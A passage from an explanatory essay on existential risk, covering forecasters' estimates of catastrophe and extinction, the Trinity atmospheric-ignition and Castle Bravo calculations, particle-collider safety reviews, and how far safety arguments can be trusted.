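| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinctions per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
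| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |
| All causes | 9% | 1% | 1 in 9 |

The last column divides one median by another, so it is only a rough guide to what any one forecaster thought. These forecasters agree with Vermeer that nuclear war and disease would almost always leave survivors, but they are much less confident about AI.

It is unclear which group's estimates are more reliable. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which existential risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the specialists dropped out. The wording of the questions may also have affected the estimates. When researchers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants.

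The short-term questions have not settled the dispute either. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 to resolve. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%, but it did reach that level. People who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about extinction as those who did badly.

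Newer estimates mostly concern AI alone, and they vary widely between groups. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%, and the average was 16.2%. Among people who came to a public event on the subject at Harvard, the median was around 50%. An expert panel cited in Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2%.

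Individuals' estimates vary much more. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Harford quotes him and mocks the habit of making up a number because the question is complicated. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society.

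David Thorstad thinks that such figures exaggerate the danger, and has criticized Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics in particular. The tournament's results partly support him. Ord's estimate of one in thirty for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from them, although Ord's also covers permanent collapse. But these two hazards make up only about a fifth of Ord's total. Without them, the total would still be roughly one in eight, with most of the risk coming from AI.

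### A small risk over many centuries

If the superforecasters are right and the risk continues at the same rate, the chance of extinction within a thousand years is about 12%. At the specialists' rate, it is about 55%. The superforecasters' figures also imply a 70% chance of at least one catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity in that time. Each would test humanity's ability to recover, and another might strike before people had recovered from the first. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that some of the worst mass extinctions in Earth's history probably came from several stresses that reinforced one another.

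All these forecasts include wars and deliberate attacks as well as accidents. If accidents made up a tenth of the superforecasters' extinction risk, and that risk stayed at the same yearly rate, the chance of an accident ending humanity in the next thousand years would be only about 1.3%. The average wait for such an accident would be about 78,000 years.

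## Unexpected results: the Trinity and Castle Bravo tests

In July 1942, a few physicists at Berkeley, California, had to decide whether an experiment they were planning could destroy the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer had gathered them to work out how an atomic bomb might function. He soon became director of Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski.

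An atomic bomb works by fission, in which heavy nuclei split. The group also discussed fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy, as they do in the Sun. The physicist Enrico Fermi had suggested a year earlier that the heat of a fission bomb might start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller asked whether that heat might also start fusion in air.

### How the air might have burned

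About four-fifths of the air is nitrogen. If two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can fuse to form a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus. This releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, millions of times as much as a chemical reaction between two molecules. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough to make more nitrogen fuse, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere like a fire.

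Two things hinder this reaction. Nuclei carry positive charges and repel each other, so they must move extremely fast to touch. Hot air also loses energy quickly, because its electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and the X-rays escape through the surrounding air. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away. A damp log goes out because it similarly loses heat faster than burning replaces it.

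Konopinski, Teller and their colleague Cloyd Marvin compared the two rates in a secret 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, often called LA-602. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so wherever the three men were unsure, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most extreme version, they ignored the repulsion between nuclei and assumed that every pair whose paths crossed would react and release the full 17.7 MeV. Even so, they found that the air always lost energy faster than fusion produced it (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

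They called the ratio of the energy the air loses to the energy fusion adds the "safety factor". The reaction dies out whenever the factor is above 1. It shrinks as the air gets hotter, because faster nuclei fuse much more often while the losses grow more slowly. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the report's abstract, which calls this decrease the "only disquieting feature" and puts the lowest value at about 1.6. The air would have to reach about 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, for the factor to fall that far.

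A margin of 1.6 would be alarmingly small if a bomb could heat the air to the temperature at which it applies. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air around an atomic bomb at about a million degrees, roughly 100,000 times lower. One reason is that the bomb also has to heat its own casing and other inert parts.

The hot region would also have to be large. In a small one, the fast particles from each reaction would fly out before giving up their energy, so Konopinski and his colleagues considered a sphere of air 57 metres in radius. By a rough calculation, heating that much air to 10 MeV would take more than 20,000 megatons, about a million times the energy of the first atomic bomb. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.) In a region that large, the X-rays would also collide with hot electrons and carry off even more energy. The three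 physicists thought this would make a chain reaction in air impossible.

They concluded more cautiously that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they could not exclude a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. Because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, they called further work "highly desirable".

Other physicists did that work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure how readily such nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the data mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion was less likely than LA-602 had assumed.

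In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* that a spreading nuclear explosion cannot occur in the Earth's air or oceans "under any circumstances". An ocean with twenty times as much deuterium could sustain one, but starting it would take about 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times the energy of the largest bomb ever exploded.

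### What the physicists knew before Trinity

LA-602 and the later studies all came after Trinity, the first nuclear test, held in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Much less is known about the wartime calculation. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan transcribes a 1991 interview in which Bethe described what happened. Oppenheimer found Teller's idea "a terrible possibility" and went to consult Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the Chicago part of the bomb project. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

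Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes Bethe as saying in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". He had noticed unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures. At Los Alamos, Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski, whose more detailed calculation satisfied Bethe completely. Konopinski and Teller seem to have written a report on the problem in 1943, but it remains unpublished, so it is unclear how closely the wartime argument matched LA-602.

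Teller was less sure than Bethe. In October 1945 he told Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists there had extrapolated further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a reason to exaggerate the contrast.

Shortly before the Trinity explosion, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe understood this as a joke to relieve the tension. But the length of the flash so startled James Conant, one of the project's leaders, that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

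The famous estimate of "three in a million" comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after talking to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage, which says that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Horgan misquotes the odds as one in three million. LA-602 contains no such probability, and Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

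Bethe was right that air either can burn or cannot, but before anyone knew which, a careful person could still have some doubt. Compton's threshold, if he ever set one, would have limited how much doubt to accept. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting later generations.

This was a transition risk, because once one explosion had failed to ignite the air, repeating it under the same conditions would have added almost no danger. Larger bombs and underwater tests raised the question again, and in 1946 Bethe called for a detailed study before any test of an improved bomb.

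There is little sign that anyone outside the project had a say. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that the scientists raised the risk with civilian authorities. In Germany, a similar question reached Hitler, if the memoir of his armaments minister, Albert Speer, is accurate. Speer recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain whether a chain reaction could be kept under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted". Germany seems to have given up on the bomb for other reasons, mostly logistical problems according to Inside Science.

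In 1946, before the first underwater test, Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. Bridgman was a Nobel laureate but admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He was especially worried that the public would turn against science if it learned that scientists had relied on flimsy evidence.

### The lithium mistake

Most of the scientists preparing Trinity were more afraid that the bomb would fail. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) describes a 214-ton steel vessel that engineers built to recover the plutonium from a dud. One physicist supposedly bet that the yield would be zero. The accepted yield is 21 kilotons. However, Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, found only about 9 kilotons from four samples of fused sand, roughly what the plutonium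 core alone would have produced.

The failed forecast at Trinity was about fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air. About three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer wrote that in his opinion nobody outside the controlled area would "in fact be measurably exposed". After the test, monitors measured fallout on ranches well beyond that area.

The Castle Bravo test went wrong in both yield and fallout. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded this hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but it released 15, about 700 times as much as Trinity.

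The fusion fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. Deuterium fuses most readily with tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that Konopinski had proposed as a fuel at the Berkeley meeting in 1942. The bomb made tritium during the explosion. When a neutron hits a nucleus of lithium-6, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium. The tritium then fuses with deuterium and releases a very fast neutron.

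Only 40% of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which, according to Sonicbomb, the designers expected to be inert. But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7, producing helium, tritium and a slower neutron. The lithium-7 therefore supplied extra fuel, and the slower neutron could then make more tritium or split uranium elsewhere in the bomb.

The same mistake affected the next test in the series, Castle Romeo, which released 11 megatons. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) gives this as three times the predicted yield. Another bomb in the series, Koon, released only 0.11 megatons, less than predicted. The organizers cancelled a later test because the results showed that the device planned for it would not work as intended.

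### Fallout on the islands

*Castle Bravo*, an official history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), estimates that about 665 islanders received too much radiation. People on Rongelap, an atoll about 200 kilometres from the explosion, noticed fallout after just over three hours. The schoolteacher there, Billiet Edmond, described a powder that gradually turned the coconut trees' leaves white.

The Americans evacuated Rongelap two days after the explosion and Utirik, farther east, the day after that. They left about 400 people on Ailuk, although they expected the dose there to be several times the limit for their own personnel. Rongelap's people returned in 1957. Kunkle and Ristvet say it is "clear beyond doubt" that the fallout harmed their health, especially the children's.

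Fallout also landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Daigo Fukuryu Maru*, about 140 kilometres from the explosion and outside the area the Americans had closed to shipping. It exposed all 23 men aboard. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September, and the cause is still in dispute. Japanese doctors blamed the radiation, while American doctors thought an infection from his many transfusions was more likely. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, which had designed the bomb, and Ristvet at an American defence agency, so their account of who was to blame needs some caution.

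They argue that the islands would have been contaminated even if Bravo had released only the expected 6 megatons. In April the 7-megaton Castle Union test sent up a cloud 29 kilometres high that spread to about 70 kilometres across in ten minutes, much like Bravo's. But the planners had drawn a danger zone that began only 24 kilometres wide. Before Bravo, the United States had tested only one bomb of more than a megaton, and its scientists had traced only about 5% of the debris.

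At a briefing the night before the test, the planners specifically considered Rongelap. They assumed the most pessimistic wind for the lower part of the cloud, calculated that fallout would take 12 to 15 hours to reach the atoll, and expected it to come down before then. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the fallout that hit Rongelap came from high in the cloud, and the low-level winds played no direct part.

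### Luck or a better kind of calculation?

Bostrom and Toby Ord both compare the ignition calculation with the one for Bravo's yield. The same scientific community got the first right and the second badly wrong. If the ignition calculation had been wrong instead, Trinity would have been a clear case of a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology whose hidden danger destroys civilization on discovery. *The Black Hole Case* notes that Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg use Bravo as an example of an incomplete model.

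Two cases are far too few to establish how often such calculations fail, although one success in two attempts sounds terrifying. The sample is also subject to an observation selection effect, because nobody would have survived to record the failure if the ignition calculation had been wrong.

The two calculations also differed in that Bravo's predicted yield of 6 megatons was a best guess, while LA-602 was meant to put an upper bound on the danger. Better data could move the Bravo estimate up or down, but they could hardly make the result in LA-602 more alarming, because Konopinski and his colleagues had already assumed more fusion than was plausible. The Oak Ridge measurements later made ignition look even less likely.

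Kunkle and Ristvet found that Bravo's designers had also calculated a maximum yield, at the organizers' request. The designers did not expect the explosion to be that large, but thought safety planning "should" allow for it. The maximum was high enough to include 15 megatons. The organizers' policy was to protect people against the maximum yield, and equipment only against the most likely one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had gone further and told planners to keep aircraft far enough away for an explosion of more than 15 megatons, which may have prevented immediate deaths. However, an official account of the fallout planning gives the upper limit as only about 8 megatons, so some people who needed the higher figure may not have received it.

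An upper bound can still fail if the calculation leaves something out. The lithium-7 mistake was a missing reaction, which pessimistic values for the other reactions would not have revealed. Wiescher and Langanke point out that LA-602 also omitted a reaction, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The omission did not affect LA-602's conclusion about ignition, because this reaction releases little energy and uses up the neutron.

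A large enough safety margin can also absorb some mistakes. Bravo released 2.5 times its expected yield. If LA-602 had underestimated the energy from fusion by the same factor, the lowest safety factor would have been 0.64 instead of 1.6, and the reaction could have spread. But that minimum applied only at temperatures far higher than any bomb could produce. At the temperatures a bomb could produce, a mistake would have had to be many powers of ten larger to matter.

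Bethe also used the stars as a separate check on the ignition calculation. The main elements in air and water are common in stars, whose centres are about twenty times as hot as he expected the air around a bomb to be. If those elements could react explosively at such temperatures, they would have done so there. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, because estimates of stars' internal temperatures also came from theory. Bravo's designers had no comparable natural evidence of how lithium-7 would behave inside a bomb.

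Bethe recalled another mistake from 1942, this one on the safe side. The Berkeley group had thought a fission bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, but later found that this was very difficult. Deuterium fuses far more readily than nitrogen, so a bomb was even less likely to ignite the air by accident.

The ignition calculation therefore deserved much more confidence than the prediction of Bravo's yield, and its success was not just luck. But in July 1945 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses, and the fullest analysis came a year later. In Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?* (2024), Wiescher said that in the early tests people "just did not know how reliable their models and assumptions were". The physicists had strong reasons to think that the reactions they had considered were safe, but less basis for assuming that they had considered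 everything.

By then they were no longer racing Hitler, since Germany had surrendered in May. According to Carr, the timetable depended partly on the Potsdam Conference, because President Truman wanted to know whether he had a working bomb before he negotiated with Stalin there. A delay for more measurements would have done real harm while the war with Japan continued, but the measurements would have helped to rule out a danger to everyone on Earth.

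## Particle colliders and how far a safety calculation can be trusted

In 1999 physicists again had to decide whether an experiment could destroy the Earth. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek had mentioned a possible disaster involving "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of an exotic form of matter. He called it "not plausible", but his comments prompted many questions from journalists. Brookhaven's director appointed Wilczek and three other physicists to review the dangers.

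### The three feared outcomes

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, examined strangelets most closely. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Some theorists have suggested that matter containing a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. A small lump of it could then turn the nuclei it touched into more strange matter, and go on growing until it had converted the whole Earth. Four things would all have to be true:

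- Strange matter is stable without the enormous pressure inside a dense star.
- Lumps small enough for a collider to make last long enough to do harm.
- The lumps have a negative charge, because positive ones would repel nuclei.
- Collisions between nuclei can actually make them.

Jaffe and colleagues gave reasons to doubt each of these, and knew of no plausible case for the last.

People also feared that a collider might make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the pull between particles is far too weak for a collider to make one. But some theories add hidden dimensions of space that might make gravity strong at very short distances. Colliding particles could then form a black hole much smaller than an atom. Physicists expect it to evaporate almost at once, as Stephen Hawking predicted, but no experiment has been sensitive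 enough to observe this evaporation directly.

The last fear was vacuum decay. Physicists think empty space can exist in different states, roughly as water can be liquid or solid, so a violent enough disturbance might tip a tiny region into a more stable state. The change would then spread at the speed of light, and not even settlements on other planets would survive it.

### Cosmic rays as a safety record

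Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, and the most energetic collide more violently than the particles in any collider. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated that about 10^47 collisions like RHIC's had already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11 over ten years. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that the chance of RHIC causing vacuum decay was below 2 × 10^-36.

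CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ordered a similar review before it started the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth, and 10^31 across the visible universe.

Cosmic-ray collisions are an inexact comparison for collider collisions because a cosmic ray hits a target that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision makes flies on at great speed. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and some of the products may be slow enough to stay in the Earth. A particle could therefore be dangerous when a collider makes it, even if it is harmless when a cosmic ray does.

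To assess the risk from strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues looked at the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. Iron nuclei from space have hit iron in its surface about 10^28 times, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. However, a fast strangelet might break up in the rock before it stopped. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space and leave slower products (*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, 1999). Forming stars would sweep these up, and a dangerous strangelet would make its star explode. Astronomers see only a few such explosions per thousand years in each galaxy, which limits how often these collisions could produce a dangerous strangelet.

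Jaffe and colleagues noted that a strangelet could escape this limit too, if it lived long enough to do harm on Earth but decayed before it reached a star. Adrian Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found further loopholes. But Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theoretical reasons for thinking that RHIC could not make a dangerous strangelet, and none of the loopholes weakened those reasons. By 2008, RHIC's results had supported them, because its collisions behaved like an extremely hot furnace, in which a strangelet would melt. Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of making one to that of "producing an icecube in a furnace", and expected LHC collisions to be at least as hot as RHIC's.

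In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) assessed the risk from black holes by looking at white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack about as much mass as the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. White dwarfs are dense enough to stop a fast, electrically neutral black hole that would pass straight through our planet. If black holes that could quickly consume the Earth were possible, cosmic rays would have made them in white dwarfs, and they would have destroyed those stars long ago. Yet some white dwarfs have lasted a billion years. In theories with seven or more dimensions, a black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would be safe for billions of years anyway.

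Ellis and colleagues found no basis for "any conceivable threat" from the LHC. The collider has since run for years, and according to *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024), searches there have found no microscopic black holes.

A more powerful collider needs a new safety calculation, because it might make something that the LHC cannot. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016), Sokolov and Pshirkov studied a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy. They ruled out stable black holes with an electric charge. For neutral ones, the evidence "leaves some loophole" in certain six-dimensional theories, though better cosmic-ray data could close it. Even in those theories, a black hole that somehow failed to evaporate would take more than 100,000 years to consume the Earth.

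### What survivors can learn from surviving

The observation selection effect that complicates humanity's own survival record also applies to the cosmic-ray argument. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out that even if vacuum decay typically sterilized a region of space every 10,000 years, the few people who existed would still have a perfect safety record.

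One remedy is to use evidence from objects whose destruction would have left us alive, such as the other planets, white dwarfs and other old stars. If a planet had collapsed into a black hole, for example, astronomers would notice its pull on its neighbours. This does not work for vacuum decay, because the bubble would expand at the speed of light and destroy us before we could see it coming.

Tegmark and Bostrom used a different clue, the date when the Earth formed. If vacuum decay strikes a region at random, once every τ years on average, the chance that it is still intact after time t is exp(−t/τ). With τ at a billion years, a region would be about 55 times as likely to be intact 5 billion years after the Big Bang as after 9 billion. Nearly all observers would then live on planets that formed early. But the Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. By comparing this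 date with an estimate of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom ruled out τ below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence, which limits the natural risk to about one in a billion a year.

They took from the Brookhaven review the estimate that nature would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as colliders would. They then divided their limit on the natural risk by a thousand, which gave an upper limit of 10^-12, or one in a trillion, on the yearly risk from accelerators. They called this "reassuringly small".

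Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, disputed Tegmark and Bostrom's use of that date to estimate the risk. Suppose that strangelets destroy planets at a constant rate. A planet that formed early and one that formed late then have the same chance of surviving their first 4.6 billion years, so we cannot infer the rate from the Earth's formation date. The date helps only if the disaster would also have stopped planets from forming later. Vacuum decay would do that, but strangelets, black holes and asteroids would not. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the date only for vacuum decay.

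Kent also rejected the division by a thousand, because under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review, the natural rate might be only ten times the accelerator's. That would give a limit on the risk of 10^-10. This doubt matters most for strangelets. For vacuum decay, natural collisions outnumber RHIC's so heavily that, by a rough calculation, a natural risk of one in a billion a year would imply a collider risk of only about 10^-36.

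The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there was no gap to close, because a planet's survival is real evidence that the danger is low. Imagine a thousand planets, of which one survives if the danger is high and nearly all survive if it is low. Tegmark and Bostrom distrusted clean records because every survivor sees one in both cases. But any particular planet is almost a thousand times as likely to survive if the danger is low. Thomas also imagines a Martian who has followed Earth's history from a safe distance. She could have seen Earth destroyed, so she can clearly learn something from its survival. Thomas thinks that someone on Earth with the same information should draw the same conclusion.

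Thomas expects controversy over his premise that people can estimate ordinary chances without adjusting for how many observers each outcome would leave. The dispute matters little for vacuum decay, because the whole history of the universe is evidence of safety if he is right, and the Earth's formation date still lets us put a limit on the risk if he is wrong.

### When a tiny chance is still too large

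Kent's objection to the word "reassuringly" goes back to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003), where he asked how small the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be for an experiment to go ahead. He calculated expected deaths by multiplying that chance by the number of people who would die. Dar and colleagues had put the risk from ten years of RHIC below 2 × 10^-8. With 6 billion people alive, that means up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit in the Brookhaven review allowed for up to 60,000. Kent thought no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

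Kent then compared colliders with nuclear waste. British policy required the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people to stay below one in a million. Scaling that standard up to everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 10^-15 a year. Kent also counted future generations. If ten billion people were alive at any time and each lived for a century, there would be 10^17 lives over the next billion years, and the limit would fall to about 10^-22 a year.

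An annual risk of 10^-12 means less than one expected death a century if we count only today's population, but 100,000 a year if we count Kent's 10^17 future lives. This difference helps to explain why Tegmark and Bostrom could find that risk reassuring and Kent could not.

A limit on a risk is the highest value the risk could have, and the true risk may be far lower. Kent accepted that the risk from RHIC was zero if current theory was right, but he objected that physicists had called the limits themselves reassuring. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk had been as high as their limit allowed, the Earth would have had only a 37% chance of surviving that long. In the first version of its review, the Brookhaven panel wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but it removed the phrase after Kent criticized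 it.

Their conclusion changed as well. Physics Today's *Experts dismiss doomsday scenarios for RHIC* (2000) quotes the original, in which "existing empirical evidence, compelling theoretical arguments, or both" ruled out a catastrophe. The final version puts well-established physical laws first. Kent believed the US government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and he did not know of Brookhaven seeking approval again.

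De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Other critics told Kent that he had ignored the benefits of research, which might one day save many lives. He agreed that benefits could justify a risk, but said that physicists would then have to make that case openly instead of calling the risk negligible. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which any new risk would be acceptable if it was smaller than the natural risk of extinction from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

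The hardest objection to answer is that limits as strict as Kent's might stop a great deal of ordinary activity. Kent thought more theoretical work and some cautious trial runs could have greatly lowered the upper bound on the risk from RHIC, but he accepted that stricter standards might delay or rule out some interesting experiments. No amount of work could show directly that a risk is below 10^-22, because the work itself might contain a mistake.

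### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what such mistakes do to a safety calculation. Experts who calculate the chance of a catastrophe are really calculating it on the assumption that their own argument is sound. The full chance also includes the risk if it is not:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it is flawed.

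In their invented example, a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose that the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a catastrophe would then have a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening:

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change it.

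The chance that a safety argument is wrong matters more when the calculated risk is smaller. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano said in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the LHC was below 10^-40. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance that the reasoning was wrong, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if it was, the total risk would still be about 10^-18, which is 10^22 times as large.

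Serious flaws are much more common than that. A statistical model cited by Ord and colleagues suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. A flaw may lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb knew the physics but left a reaction out of their model. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their limit, and if each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the selection effect only after RHIC had been running for five years.

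Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and CERN's argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument that it was, and thought the CERN review should not be treated as final.

One reply is that this last factor may be negligible, because a mistake in a safety argument does not create a danger. In 1999 Wilczek gave theoretical reasons why colliders could not make black holes, and advances in string theory later undermined those reasons. Other arguments took their place, and nobody found a real threat. Jaffe and colleagues likewise argued that the loopholes in the cosmic-ray evidence, even if real, would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the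 total risk in the invented example stays at about one in a billion.

Ord and colleagues accept part of this. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but nobody has suggested how it could, and not dropping it seems just as likely to. But physicists had described possible ways for a collider to cause a disaster. If the safety argument is wrong, the chance of disaster depends on the kind of mistake. An arithmetic error has no bearing on whether strangelets exist. A wrong theory is more worrying, because whatever physicists have misunderstood might be what makes the disaster possible.

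For strangelets, a value far below 1 in 1,000 seems reasonable, since four unlikely things would all have to be true for them to be dangerous. We cannot list such conditions for a danger that nobody has thought of. The best evidence of safety in that case is the cosmic-ray record, which does not depend on knowing the mechanism, though it is weaker for anything that is dangerous only when it moves slowly.

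A second, independent argument can reduce the risk far more than refining the first, because their chances of failure are multiplied together, as with independent safety barriers. In the invented example, a second argument as reliable as the first would cut the total risk from one in a million to about two in a billion.

Giddings and Mangano's argument about black holes has several such layers. A black hole would be dangerous only if it did not evaporate. It would also have to lose its electric charge, because charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, and neither has been harmed. Finally, it would have to be able to consume the Earth without also destroying white dwarfs.

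The first two layers of safeguards benefit from sharing assumptions, although this usually weakens a set of safeguards. Ellis and colleagues note that black holes would evaporate and lose their charge through closely related processes. A black hole that could not evaporate would probably also keep its charge, and that kind has already been ruled out. Sokolov and Pshirkov think a black hole might lose its charge without being able to evaporate, so they also checked neutral black holes.

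Kent warned that theory and astronomical evidence are not fully independent, because physicists need theory to interpret the evidence. The reviewers were not independent either. Mangano also co-wrote CERN's review, and four of its five authors worked at CERN. Kent wanted the debate to include experts with no stake in the experiment. Ord and colleagues suggested a "red team" that would try to show the danger was real.

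### Could future technology trigger vacuum decay?

*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, published by Stone, Saleh and colleagues in October 2025, reports what they believe is the first structured survey of physicists on vacuum decay. They invited 105 experts, and 20 replied. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6% chance that our vacuum is metastable, meaning that a more stable state exists and decay is physically possible. Seven answered between 70% and 95%, mostly because the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, predicts metastability. Another seven gave 10% or less, often because they doubted that the theory holds at the very high energies involved. The other six said 50%, and many of them meant by this that nobody knows.

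Stone and colleagues then asked how likely it was that, if the vacuum is metastable, arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. They report a mean of 18.8%, although the individual answers they describe imply a mean of at least 25%. Few of the 20 respondents gave an answer near either figure. Eleven answered zero, and five answered 90% or more.

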